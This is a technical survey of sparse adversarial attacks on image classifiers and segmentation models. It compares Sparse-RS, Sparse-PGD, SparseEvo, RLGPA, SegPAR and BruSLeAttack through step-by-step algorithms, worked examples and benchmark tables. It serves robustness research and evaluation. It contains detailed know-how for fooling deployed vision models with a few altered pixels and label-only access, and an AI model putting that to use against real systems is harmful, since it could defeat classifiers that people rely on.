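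Zhong and Liu attacked 14 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by changing 20 pixels per image, and whether Sparse-RS or Sparse-PGD was stronger depended on how the classifier was trained. The better version of Sparse-PGD was stronger on all six classifiers trained against ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks, lowering robust accuracy by 3 to 7 points more than Sparse-RS. Sparse-RS was stronger on all eight trained against ℓ∞ or sparse attacks. Its lead was at most about 3 points on the ℓ∞ group but 7 to 39 points on the sparse group, where gradients are least reliable. Zhong and Liu used better settings for Sparse-RS than the original ones, so poor tuning of Sparse-RS doesn't explain Sparse-PGD's wins.

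Gradients helped more on some larger images. Zhong and Liu trained an ordinary network on traffic-sign images resized to 224 × 224 and let each attack change up to 600 pixels. The network kept 18.0% accuracy under Sparse-RS and 0.3% under Sparse-PGD. On ImageNet with 50 pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that one version of Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS on three of five models. The largest gap was on XCiT, a transformer, which classified 40.3% of images correctly under Sparse-RS and 30.5% under Sparse-PGD.

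The same paper then combined the two approaches in an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It uses gradients to propose which pixels to swap and which colours to insert but, like Sparse-RS, keeps a proposal only if the true loss falls. In 17 of 18 settings, GRS was stronger than the full ensemble or within one percentage point of it. Making GRS accept every proposal left 9 to 29 percentage points more images correctly classified. This supports the view that earlier gradient attacks were weaker than Sparse-RS largely because they acted on gradient predictions without checking them. But each GRS step takes about three times as much computation as a Sparse-RS query and requires access to the network.

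Gradients are impractical to compute for some classifiers, even with full access. ABS, a digit classifier designed to resist attacks, runs 50 steps of gradient descent for each prediction and repeats this 1,000 times. An earlier black-box attack that changed 12 pixels had produced a robust error of 31% on ABS and 23% on its binary version. On 100 digits, Croce and colleagues raised these to 55% and 51% with Sparse-RS, so both were much less robust than the earlier tests indicated.

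### Patches and frames with the same query limit

For patches and frames, Croce and colleagues used the same two networks and the same limit of 10,000 queries. All the attacks in this table are untargeted.

| Change | Pixels that may change | Success, VGG | Success, ResNet | Median queries, VGG and ResNet | White-box success, VGG and ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 50 (0.1%) | 97.6% | 94.6% | 88 and 150 | about 83% and 76% |
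| Scattered | 150 (0.3%) | 100% | 100% | 25 and 49 | not reported |
| 20 × 20 patch | 400 (0.8%) | 87.8% | 79.5% | 429 and 438 | 98.3% and 82.2% |
| Frame of width 2 | 1,776 (3.5%) | 90.2% | 94.0% | 763 and 588 | 100% and 100% |

Sparse-RS outperforms the white-box attack PGD₀ on scattered pixels, but does worse than the white-box attacks for patches (LOAP) and frames (a gradient attack restricted to the border). The gap is wider for targeted attacks with 50,000 queries. A 40 × 40 patch (1,600 pixels) reached the target class on 72.7% of images for VGG and 55.6% for ResNet, compared with 99.4% and 94.8% for LOAP. Targeted frames of width 3 (2,652 pixels) succeeded on 65.7% of images for VGG and 88.0% for ResNet, while the white-box frames always succeeded.

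This is probably because much of the difficulty with scattered pixels is choosing their positions, and a gradient step followed by a projection works badly for that. Patch and frame attacks mostly have to choose colours, which ordinary projected gradient descent handles well.

Tests of Patch-RS support the same conclusion. Success on VGG fell from 87.8% to 76.8% with nine moves for every content change, but only to 87.5% with nine content changes for every move. The search has to move the patch sometimes, but queries that change its content help much more.

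The form of the proposals also affects the success rate. When Croce and colleagues kept Square Attack's squares entirely inside the two-pixel frame, the attack succeeded 77.8% of the time on VGG and 80.7% on ResNet. Letting the squares extend beyond the frame added more than 12 percentage points on each network.

### One patch for every image

The attacks so far compute a separate change for each image. A universal targeted patch has to push any image towards one chosen class, wherever the attacker places the patch. Croce and colleagues find one by inserting the same patch into 30 training images at random positions and minimising the sum of the 30 losses. Every 10,000 iterations they draw new images and positions, so that the patch doesn't come to depend on the old ones. A full run has 100,000 iterations of 30 images each, so it sends about 3 million images to the network, although the paper's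 main text gives the total as 100,000 queries.

The tests covered ten target classes, with patches of 50 × 50 pixels (2,500 pixels, or 5.0% of the image) and frames of width 6 (5,232 pixels, or 10.4%). The test images were new, and each patch appeared at 100 random positions on each of 500 images.

| Method | Patch, VGG | Patch, ResNet | Frame, VGG | Frame, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the other network (PGD) | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
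| Best method with estimated gradients | 45.8% | 15.5% | 41.8% | 53.5% |
| Sparse-RS with Square Attack updates | 72.9% | 29.6% | 43.0% | 63.6% |
| Patch-RS or Frame-RS | 70.8% | 30.4% | 55.5% | 65.3% |

The special update rule for patches gave no clear advantage here. The two random searches differ by about 2 points on VGG and 1 point on ResNet, both less than the variation between runs.

Effective universal patches and frames do exist for these networks. When tested on the network used to create them, white-box PGD patches worked on 99.6% of new images for VGG and 94.9% for ResNet, and frames worked on 99.4% and 99.8%. Patches and frames made on one network almost never worked on the other, so an attacker without access to the target gained little from making them on a substitute.

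Success rates also varied widely between target classes. Patch-RS patches for "digital clock" succeeded on 97.0% of placements for VGG and 92.5% for ResNet. Patches for "colobus", a monkey, succeeded on 80.1% for VGG and never for ResNet. With only ten classes, a different random choice could have changed the averages considerably.

### Comparing scattered and contiguous pixels

In the untargeted tests, an attacker who could place pixels anywhere needed far fewer of them to fool these two networks. Changing 50 scattered pixels fooled both networks more often than changing a patch of 400 pixels did. With 150 scattered pixels the success rate was 100%, and a budget of 400 would also reach 100% because it allows all the same changes. On ResNet, even the white-box patch attack reached only 82.2%.

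The frame results are less clear. Frame-RS changed 1,776 pixels and still failed on 9.8% of images for VGG, but the white-box attack found a working frame for every image, so Frame-RS's failures come from its search. The comparison doesn't show how many pixels a frame needs, because it didn't include a search for the narrowest frame that works.

Which of the two networks is more robust also depends on the shape of the mask. ResNet resisted patches better than VGG, but frames fooled ResNet more often, with a gap of 22 points in the targeted test.

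Zhong and Liu come closest to an equal comparison. They adapted Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD to several shapes with similar pixel counts and tested them on ImageNet-100. An ordinarily trained ResNet-34, with 83.0% accuracy on clean images, kept the following accuracies under attack:

| Shape | Pixels that may change | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, better version | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 200 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
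| Two 10 × 10 patches | up to 200 | 13.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| One full row | 224 | 54.8% | 5.2% | 5.2% |

Scattered pixels are still the most effective, but the difference between shapes is much smaller with the ensemble than with Sparse-RS. A gradient attack can find a damaging row for most images, although a single row would look nearly harmless compared with 200 scattered pixels if only Sparse-RS were used.

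A strict comparison of the shapes would require the smallest successful pixel count for each, which no attack here can guarantee. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, the pixel counts also differ by a factor of up to 35, and each shape has its own proposal rule and tuning. In the targeted attacks, the limit was 100,000 queries for scattered pixels and 50,000 for the other two shapes. The success rates for scattered pixels cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, but the paper does not specify whether the same is true for patches and frames.

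Patches and frames also cover different parts of the image. A patch can move onto the object and hide some of it, so part of its success may come from covering useful features. A frame stays at the edge, where it usually covers background. This difference would remain even if the patch and frame had the same number of pixels.

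## SparseEvo: pasting in pixels from an image of another class

Sparse-RS can't work without class scores. The median 50-pixel attack on VGG took 88 queries, and an attacker who saw only labels would have received the same label for each of the first 87.

Label-only attackers therefore usually start from an image with the wrong label and restore clean pixels. Each query then tests whether the image still fools the classifier without certain changes. The attacker always has a working adversarial image, so they can stop at any time or use more queries to make the perturbation sparser.

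### Pointwise, the predecessor

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) introduced the first well-known attack of this kind, Pointwise, in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They used it to test ABS, their own digit classifier, because an attack that needs only labels still works when a defence hides its gradients. Pointwise adds salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) until the classifier makes a mistake. It then goes through the changed pixels repeatedly, resetting each one to its clean value if the image is still misclassified without it. It stops when it can't reset any single pixel, though a completely different set of pixels might fool the classifier with fewer changes.

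In colour images, Pointwise resets one channel of one pixel per query. This is practical for a digit of 784 grey pixels, but an ImageNet picture has 150,528 channel values, and in a targeted attack nearly all of them differ from the clean image at the start. With 20,000 queries, Pointwise can restore at most 13.3% of them. A pixel counts as changed until all three of its channels are clean again, so if the restored values are spread at random, only 0.133³, or 0.23%, of the pixels are fully restored. The sparsity would therefore be about 0.9977 even if every restoration succeeded. Vo and colleagues measured a median of 0.9975. We can learn almost nothing about the classifier from this number, because the attack ran out of queries long before it had tried every value once.

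### One generation of SparseEvo

Vo and colleagues instead propose SparseEvo, which restores many whole pixels at a time. It searches only over the mask and takes all colours from a fixed replacement image x′. In a targeted attack, x′ is a randomly chosen photograph of the target class that the model classifies correctly.

The search begins with a mask that is 1 wherever x and x′ differ, which for two photographs is nearly everywhere. The attack makes ten versions of this mask, each set to 0 at a random 0.4% of the image's pixels (200 pixels on ImageNet, 4 on CIFAR-10). If the image made with a version no longer gets the wrong label, the attack draws another version. A mask's fitness, where lower is better, is the ℓ2 distance between its image and the clean image, or infinity if its image doesn't get the wrong label.

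Each generation then costs one query:

1. Pick two masks at random from the population, leaving out the best one.
2. Mix them by copying each entry from one or the other with equal probability (uniform crossover).
3. Multiply the mixture by the best mask, entry by entry, so that a pixel stays on only if it is on in both.
4. Switch off a random fraction μ of the remaining ones (mutation).
5. Build the image, query the model and compute the fitness.
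6. If the child is better than the worst mask in the population, put it in that mask's place.

On ImageNet, μ is 0.004 for untargeted attacks and 0.001 for targeted ones. On CIFAR-10 it is ten times as high.

Here is one generation on a grey image of eight pixels, with a population of four masks:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between x′ and x | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
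| Mask A (the best) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mask B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mask D (the worst) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Entry copied from | B | B | C | C | C | C | B | C |
| Mixture of B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixture × A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Child, after mutation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

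The ℓ2 distances of A, B, C and D are 0.95, 1.26, 1.28 and 1.41. The child keeps pixels 1, 4 and 5, so its distance is √(0.25 + 0.04 + 0.36) ≈ 0.81. If the model still returns the wrong label, the child replaces D and becomes the new best mask. Otherwise its fitness is infinite and the attack discards it.

### Why a dropped pixel never returns

Steps 3 and 4 can only remove pixels from the best mask, so every child is a subset of the best mask at that moment. Removing pixels never increases the ℓ2 distance (see the weighted sum in the section on parametrisation), so a child that keeps the wrong label and drops at least one differing pixel always becomes the new best mask. Each best mask is therefore contained in the one before it, and a pixel that has left the best mask can't come back.

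Under the pseudocode, recombination has no effect after nine successful children, a consequence that Vo and colleagues do not discuss. The starting masks are all at least as far from the clean image as the first best mask, so successful children replace them first. After nine successes, the population of ten consists of the first best mask and nine successive children, each contained in the previous one. Any two masks picked in step 1 then contain the current best mask, so their mixture has a 1 wherever the best mask does. Multiplying the mixture by the best mask in step 3 gives the best mask back unchanged.

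Over a whole ImageNet attack, recombination can remove at most 9 × 200 = 1,800 pixels, or 3.6% of the image, so any further reduction must come from mutation. After its first few successes, SparseEvo simply switches off a random 0.1% of the remaining pixels and keeps the result if the label doesn't change.

The published measurements fit this interpretation. Vo and colleagues found that the mutation rate affected the results more than the population size, which made little difference. In a targeted test on 100 ImageNet pairs, the mean sparsity was 0.46 after 2,000 queries. Reaching that level by removing 0.1% of the remaining pasted pixels at a time takes about 780 successful mutations, or roughly two in every five queries.

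It also means that the choice of fitness function hardly matters. Vo and colleagues report that ℓ2 worked better than ℓ1, but with one mask inside the other, the smaller one must score better under both norms. The two norms can give different rankings only for the ten masks at the start.

The search can drop the wrong pixel early. Suppose the classifier in the example returns the wrong label if pixel 3 comes from x′, or if pixels 1, 4 and 5 all do. All four masks and the child satisfy this rule. The child can't lose another pixel without breaking it, so the search ends with three changed pixels, although pixel 3 alone would have been enough, with a slightly smaller ℓ2 distance (0.80). Masks B and C still contain pixel 3 after the child has replaced D, but step 3 removes it from every later child.

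Something like this seems to happen in practice. In a targeted CIFAR-10 test, SparseEvo's mean sparsity reached 0.025, about 26 pixels, after 2,000 queries and was still 0.025 after 20,000. With so few pixels left, the attack can only try them one at a time, and the other 18,000 queries are enough to try each one almost 700 times. It had evidently reached masks from which it couldn't remove any single pixel, which is also where Pointwise stops.

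Vo and colleagues tested a version whose mutation also switches some pixels back on. It converged slightly more slowly on CIFAR-10, so they kept the simpler rule. Switching pixels back on probably wastes queries early in the search, when most removals still succeed. It would be more useful after the sparsity has stopped falling.

### How few pixels it needs

The main ImageNet experiment used ResNet-50 and 200 correctly classified images, with five target classes per image in the targeted attacks. The table gives median sparsity and the corresponding number of pixels out of 50,176.

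| Attack | Queries | Median sparsity | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, PGD₀ | white-box | 0.0005 | 25 |
| Untargeted, Pointwise | 5,000 | 0.0012 | 60 |
| Untargeted, SparseEvo | 2,000 | 0.0008 | 40 |
| Untargeted, SparseEvo | 5,000 | 0.0008 | 40 |
| Targeted, PGD₀ | white-box | 0.0061 | 306 |
| Targeted, Pointwise | 20,000 | 0.9975 | 50,051 |
| Targeted, SparseEvo | 10,000 | 0.0511 | 2,564 |
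| Targeted, SparseEvo | 20,000 | 0.0076 | 381 |

Untargeted attacks had levelled off by 2,000 queries, but targeted attacks were still improving at 10,000, where the median number of changed pixels was more than six times as high as at 20,000. In the paper's opening example, Vo and colleagues changed 78 pixels to get a traffic light classified as a "street sign", but a typical targeted attack changes about five times as many.

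On CIFAR-10, SparseEvo needed fewer pixels than the white-box attack PGD₀. Its median in untargeted attacks was 5 pixels after 200 queries, compared with 6 for PGD₀ and 8 for Pointwise. In targeted attacks it needed 26 pixels after 2,000 queries, while PGD₀ needed 72. PGD₀ is a weak benchmark, as the section on Sparse-PGD showed, so beating it is a modest achievement.

### Group size explains much of the lead over Pointwise

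The size of the pixel groups SparseEvo restores explains its advantage over Pointwise better than evolution does. Vo and colleagues partly credit evolution because it improves on good earlier solutions, while Pointwise is greedy and random, but SparseEvo soon becomes greedy and random too.

They tested this to some extent by letting Pointwise restore several channel values per query. The figures are mean sparsities on 100 targeted ImageNet pairs:

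| Values restored per query | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original Pointwise) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| SparseEvo | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With large groups, progress is quick at first and then slows, because a large random group is more likely to include a value that the attack still needs. Small groups fail less often but take too long. SparseEvo avoids this choice by making its group a fixed fraction of the remaining pixels, so it removes about 50 pixels at a time initially and 5 when 5,000 remain. It also clears all three channels of a pixel at once, whereas Pointwise has to pick the same pixel three times.

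Another option is to take a good label-only attack that changes every pixel and make it sparse. Vo and colleagues did this with HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the decision boundary from labels. After each step, their version sorts the pixels by how much they have changed and uses a binary search to find how few of the changes it can keep. On 100 targeted CIFAR-10 pairs, its mean sparsity was 0.82 after 500 queries and 0.94 after 20,000. Each binary search uses queries, and the next HopSkipJump step changes the whole image again.

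The comparison may be unfair, however. According to the paper, the baseline's projection keeps the pixels that differ least from the clean image, but it should keep those that differ most. Unless that description is a mistake, the baseline discarded its most useful pixels.

### Vision transformers

Vo and colleagues also attacked ViT-B/16, in what they describe as the first test of a vision transformer against sparse label-only attacks. On 100 ImageNet images, they compared the share of attacks that each model withstood:

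| Attack | Pixels allowed | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, PGD₀ | 100 | 5% | 31% |
| Untargeted, SparseEvo, 5,000 queries | 100 | 17% | 35% |
| Targeted, SparseEvo, 10,000 queries | 1,003 | 66.8% | 20% |
| Targeted, SparseEvo, 20,000 queries | 1,003 | 2.2% | 2.4% |

The SparseEvo paper concludes that the transformer is less susceptible than ResNet-50, but this holds only for the untargeted attacks. With 10,000 queries, the targeted attack succeeded far more often against the transformer than against ResNet-50, and with 20,000 there was no difference between the two models.

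Later results are mixed on whether ResNet-50 or the transformer is more robust. When Zhou and colleagues reran the untargeted SparseEvo attack with 5,000 queries and a sparsity limit of 0.005, it fooled ResNet-50 on 72.0% of images and the transformer on 93.0%. Their own attack, described below, showed the opposite pattern at a limit of 0.001, fooling ResNet-50 on 89.0% of images and the transformer on 63.0%.

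### What the replacement image contributes

Random noise will almost never receive one chosen label out of 1,000, so a targeted SparseEvo attack needs a real photograph as x′.

In an untargeted attack, where any wrong label will do, SparseEvo starts from the clean image with added noise. Vo and colleagues found salt-and-pepper noise more effective than uniform or Gaussian noise, probably because it leaves many pixels untouched, whereas Gaussian noise changes nearly every pixel. The first mask has ones only where the two images differ, so the search starts with fewer changed pixels to remove. Salt-and-pepper noise also makes each changed pixel black or white, which gives that pixel more influence than a small shift in colour would.

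This difference in starting images probably explains some of the gap between untargeted and targeted results, though reaching one particular class is harder from any starting image.

A targeted attack can also start closer to the clean image. In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) inserted only the important part of a target-class photograph, such as a lion's face. They found this part with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that matter most to a second model, and smoothed the map so that it covered a connected region. They then scaled the cut-outs, moved them to random places and blended them into the clean image, producing 50 candidates per image. They submitted these in order of distance from the clean image and used the first that received the target label, usually one of the first ten.

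Their test ran the Boundary Attack, a label-only attack that moves along the decision boundary towards the clean image, against the Inception-v3 network on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. An attack succeeded when its ℓ2 distance fell below 25.89. The median number of queries was 5,485 when the attack started from the closest full photograph of the target class and 1,541 when it started from a pasted cut-out, a reduction of 72%. Some tuning lowered the median to 1,028, which gives the headline reduction of 81%. The cut-out also raised the success rate within the first 1,000 queries from 9% to 38%, and to 49% with tuning.

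The Boundary Attack isn't sparse, so the saving may not carry over to SparseEvo, where x′ was always a full photograph. Still, the idea looks well suited to SparseEvo. If a cut-out covers a tenth of the image, the first mask has about 5,000 ones instead of 50,000. In the test on 100 ImageNet pairs, SparseEvo took between 4,000 and 8,000 queries to reach a mask that small. But starting from a cut-out would prevent it from ever changing a pixel outside the cut-out, even a useful one.

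Diehl and colleagues also doubt whether their results should count as adversarial. Some of their starting images were within the distance limit before the attack began. They argue that if a picture visibly contains both a car and a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" hasn't made much of a mistake. This objection applies less to scattered pixels because they don't show a recognisable object.

SparseEvo doesn't produce patches, even if it starts from one, because random removals soon leave holes in the patch and nothing in the search fills them. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) says that SparseEvo's binary masks "cannot define contiguous regions". This is wrong if taken literally, since a binary mask can define a square patch. The paper's own attack, DevoPatch, instead evolves whole numbers that describe the patch.

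### Restoring pixels in a better order

Like SparseEvo, RLGPA, the 2026 attack by Zhou and colleagues, restores a small fraction of the remaining changes at a time. But it first divides all of those changes into separate groups of about 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4%, so it never tests the same change twice in one round. It tests up to 32 groups, then regroups whatever is left.

The attack can order the restorations in three ways. It can start with the smallest changes, or form random groups and start with those whose average change is largest. It can also record which values were in groups that it could restore safely, and try groups of those values first. A small neural network picks the order and group size based on recent progress. The network learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for actions that restore more values, and keeps what it has learned from one image to the next.

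The table gives median numbers of changed channel values, calculated from the published sparsities. σ-zero has full access to the model.

| Attack | Queries | SparseEvo | RLGPA | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 65 | 267 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 56 | 26 | 11 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 346 | 60 | 15 |
| ImageNet, targeted | 10,000 | 4,140 | 1,746 | 135 |
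| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 1,054 | 512 | 135 |

With enough queries, RLGPA changes roughly half as many values as SparseEvo in targeted attacks, though SparseEvo was well ahead on CIFAR-10 at 1,000 queries. RLGPA's advantage may be smaller when counted in pixels, because it can restore one channel of a pixel and leave the other two changed. Its 512 changed values could therefore lie in anywhere from 171 to 512 pixels, while SparseEvo's 1,054 lie in about 351.

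Zhou and colleagues call RLGPA's sparsity comparable to that of the white-box attacks. This is fair for PGD₀, but σ-zero, which they extended to targeted attacks themselves, changed only about a quarter as many values as RLGPA on ImageNet. Much sparser adversarial images therefore exist, although they may use colours that x′ doesn't contain.

The learning seems to matter less than the paper's title implies. In targeted CIFAR-10 tests, the full attack changed a median of 24.5 values. A version that always used the memory-based order with one group size changed 25.5, a difference chance could easily explain. When the attack kept its original groups instead of rebuilding them, the median rose to 128. The memory-based order was most useful late in the search, when it removed 0.46 values per query, compared with 0.04 for the smallest-first order.

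The same paper shows that a baseline can perform much worse than originally reported. On ImageNet, its untargeted SparseEvo attack changed a median of about 115 pixels, nearly three times the 40 that Vo and colleagues reported for the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10, the median was 22 pixels instead of 5. Counting channel values instead of pixels can't explain the difference, because SparseEvo replaces whole pixels. The targeted results were slightly better than the originals, so the untargeted runs may have used a less suitable starting image or mutation rate.

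### Segmentation, where labels show progress

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attacker who sees only the output labels can count how many labels a perturbation changes. Even a small perturbation may change a few, which gives the attacker a gradual signal that a single-label classifier doesn't provide. The attack can therefore start from the clean image and add perturbed pixels.

Song and colleagues take this approach in SegPAR. They first adapted Pointwise and SparseEvo by counting an image as adversarial when at least a chosen share of its labels is wrong. Searching the whole image at once tends to use up the queries on a few large or easy regions, so SegPAR itself splits the scene into the regions that the model assigns to each class, such as road, car or person. In each region, a small network is trained by reinforcement learning to choose which pixels to change and which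 of the eight corner colours to give them.

SegPAR's reward compares each pixel's label with the original prediction. The reward is +1 for a newly wrong label, −1 for one that reverts to the original, and 0 for a switch between two wrong labels. An earlier version rewarded every label that differed from the previous step, so changing a road pixel from "car" back to "road" was rewarded even though it undid progress.

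Song and colleagues measured the damage by mean IoU, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by their combined area and averages over the classes. These are results on 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes collection, with up to 1,000 queries each:

| Model | No attack | Pointwise | SparseEvo | SegPAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 (convolutional) | 0.798 | 0.433 (5.7% of pixels) | 0.228 (5.4%) | 0.101 (3.3%) |
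| SegFormer (transformer) | 0.802 | 0.594 (10.5%) | 0.602 (5.3%) | 0.341 (4.0%) |
| DeepLabV3, adversarially trained | 0.710 | 0.502 (25.6%) | 0.502 (9.6%) | 0.428 (4.2%) |

SegPAR did more damage with fewer pixels in all three cases. Adversarial training helped considerably on these large images but much less on the smaller images in VOC2012, where SegPAR reduced the trained model's score from 0.828 to 0.297 by changing 2.7% of the pixels. Song and colleagues suggest that large images protect the model partly because they give the attacker more positions to search.

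Plain random search also works on segmentation labels. Song and colleagues ran Sparse-RS with their label-based reward in place of class scores, and the attack reduced DeepLabV3's score on Cityscapes to 0.152 by changing 4.9% of the pixels. The adapted SparseEvo left the score higher because it had to start from a heavily altered image and use its 1,000 queries to reduce the changes.

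## BruSLeAttack: pasting in pixels from an image of random colours

A targeted SparseEvo attack needs a photograph of the target class because the attacker sees only labels. An attacker who also sees class scores can keep any change that raises the target class's probability, even from 0.0001 to 0.0003, so the replacement image x′ doesn't have to belong to any class.

Vo and colleagues use this in BruSLeAttack. They generate x′ once by randomly setting each channel of each pixel to 0 or 1, so every pixel has one of the eight corner colours. The attack then searches only over masks with exactly k ones, so it always uses its whole budget, as Sparse-RS does.

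### One round of the search

The attack tries ten random masks and keeps the one with the lowest loss, using the same losses as Sparse-RS. It also keeps two counts for each pixel i. The first, n_i, is the number of rounds in which the pixel belonged to the current mask or the proposed one, and it starts at 1 for pixels in the first mask. The second, a_i, is the number of rounds in which the attack dropped the pixel and the loss did not fall. Together they give the pixel a weight:

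α_i = (a_i + 0.01) / (n_i + 0.01)

A pixel that has never been in a mask has a weight of 1. Its weight drops to about 0.01 when it first enters a mask, and rises again only if the attack tries removing it and this does not lower the loss.

Each round has five steps:

1. Set λ, the share of the mask to replace.
2. Choose which pixels to keep, with probabilities proportional to α_i.
3. Fill the free places with pixels from outside the mask, with probabilities proportional to α_i × d_i.
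4. Build the image, query the model and compute the loss.
5. Keep the new mask if the loss has fallen, otherwise return to the old one. Update the counts either way.

Each value d_i in the dissimilarity map is the difference between x and x′ at one pixel, averaged over the three channels. The map favours pixels whose colour would change a lot and excludes a black pixel whose replacement is also black.

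Vo and colleagues treat the weights as parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. The attack uses only the mean of this distribution, which is each weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The update is also unusual. A standard Bayesian update would add the number of times each pixel came up, so no weight could fall, whereas here a weight starts at 1 and can never exceed it. The weights are easier to understand as a record of failed removals. (One printed equation counts the pixels that a failed proposal added, but the pseudocode counts the ones it dropped, which fits the aim of protecting useful pixels.)

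The attack should exchange a large share of the mask's pixels in early rounds and a smaller share later. But the printed formula for this share in round t, λ = λ₀(t^0.24 + 0.997^t), makes it grow. With λ₀ = 0.05, the setting for targeted ImageNet attacks, λ rises from 10% in the first round to 46% in round 10,000. The exponent 0.24 probably lacks a minus sign. With −0.24, λ falls from 10% to 0.5%, so the attack would exchange 19 pixels of a 200-pixel mask in the first round and one in the last.

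### Two rounds with four pixels

This example uses a grey image of four pixels, a budget of k = 2 and invented losses. Each round replaces one pixel.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean value x | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Replacement value x′ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference d | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| First mask, loss 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weights at the start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
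| Round 1 proposal, loss 2.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights after round 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Round 2 proposal, loss 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights after round 2 | 0.34 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In round 1, pixels 1 and 2 are equally likely to stay, and the attack happens to drop pixel 1. Pixels 3 and 4 have equal weights, but pixel 4 would change much more, so it has an 82% chance of entering. Pixel 4 enters, but the loss rises, so the attack goes back to the first mask.

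In round 2, pixel 1 has a 99% chance of staying because its removal failed. Pixel 4 now has a low weight, so pixel 3 has a 96% chance of entering despite its small difference. The loss falls, so the attack keeps the new mask. Pixel 1's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.34 because it spent another round in the mask without a failed removal. The lower weight makes the attack more likely to try removing it again later.

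One query can't show whether the loss rose in round 1 because pixel 1 was removed or because pixel 4 was added, but the update protects pixel 1 and penalises pixel 4 either way. The feedback is even coarser early in a real attack, when one failed proposal protects all 19 pixels it dropped.

The weights also have little influence on which new pixels enter the mask when the image is large. With the corrected schedule and a 200-pixel budget, the attack draws fewer than 18,000 new pixels in 10,000 rounds, so most of an ImageNet picture's 50,176 pixels are never tried. Untried pixels all have a weight of 1 and differ only in their dissimilarity map values. The record of failed removals mainly affects which pixels stay.

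### Is the masked problem equivalent to the original?

The original problem is to find the best image that differs from x in at most k pixels. Vo and colleagues replace it with a search for the best mask and offer a proof that the two are equivalent. They start from the composition rule and rearrange it to

(1 − m) ⊙ (x̃ − x) = m ⊙ (x′ − x̃)

Each mask therefore produces exactly one image, so searching over masks is the same as searching over the images they produce. But the proof starts from an equation that assumes every changed pixel takes its colour from x′. It does not cover images with other colours, which may be better, as the three-pixel example in the section on parametrisation showed.

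The restriction probably matters most when k is very small. In an untargeted test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, BruSLeAttack succeeded on 27.9% with one pixel and 1,000 queries, and on 86.4% with five pixels. There are only 1,024 one-pixel masks, so if the search rarely repeated a mask, it tried nearly all of them. Most of its one-pixel failures would then be images where changing any single pixel to its assigned colour doesn't fool the model, though another colour might have worked on some of them.

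Vo and colleagues also repeated a targeted CIFAR-10 experiment with ten different random x′ for each of 9,000 pairs of image and target class. With ten pixels, the average success rate stayed between 68.1% and 68.7%. The choice of x′ therefore hardly affects the average, although a particular attack may succeed with one x′ and fail with another.

### Does the smaller search space help?

The paper's phrase "eight times smaller" applies only to the list of single-pixel changes, as the section on parametrisation explained. In appendix H, Vo and colleagues count the ways to choose all k pixels, and by that count their search space is smaller than Sparse-RS's by a factor of 8^k, or about 10^181 for 200 pixels.

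This reduction didn't help Sparse-RS. When Vo and colleagues gave it fixed random colours, its targeted success rate on ImageNet went from 79.1% to 79.3% with 200 pixels and 10,000 queries, and fell from 69.3% to 67.3% with 500 pixels and 4,000 queries. BruSLeAttack's advantage must therefore come from how it chooses pixels.

They also ran BruSLeAttack without the dissimilarity map on 500 pairs of image and target class:

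| Pixels | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack without the map | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 38.4% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 48.4% | 53.4% | 54.2% |
| 300 | 4,000 | 57.6% | 71.6% | 75.6% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 92.0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

Without the map, BruSLeAttack had no lead with 100 pixels, but it kept 14 points of its 18-point lead with 300 pixels and 4,000 queries. Those 14 points could come from the learned weights or from the different schedule for swapping pixels. A run with equal weights and the same schedule would separate the two, but the paper doesn't include one.

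### Results on ImageNet

The main targeted test used 200 images with five target classes each. The figures are success rates.

| Pixels | Queries | ResNet-50, Sparse-RS | ResNet-50, BruSLeAttack | ViT-B/16, Sparse-RS | ViT-B/16, BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,000 | 49.9% | 57.3% | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 79.1% | 82.7% | 45.2% | 49.0% |
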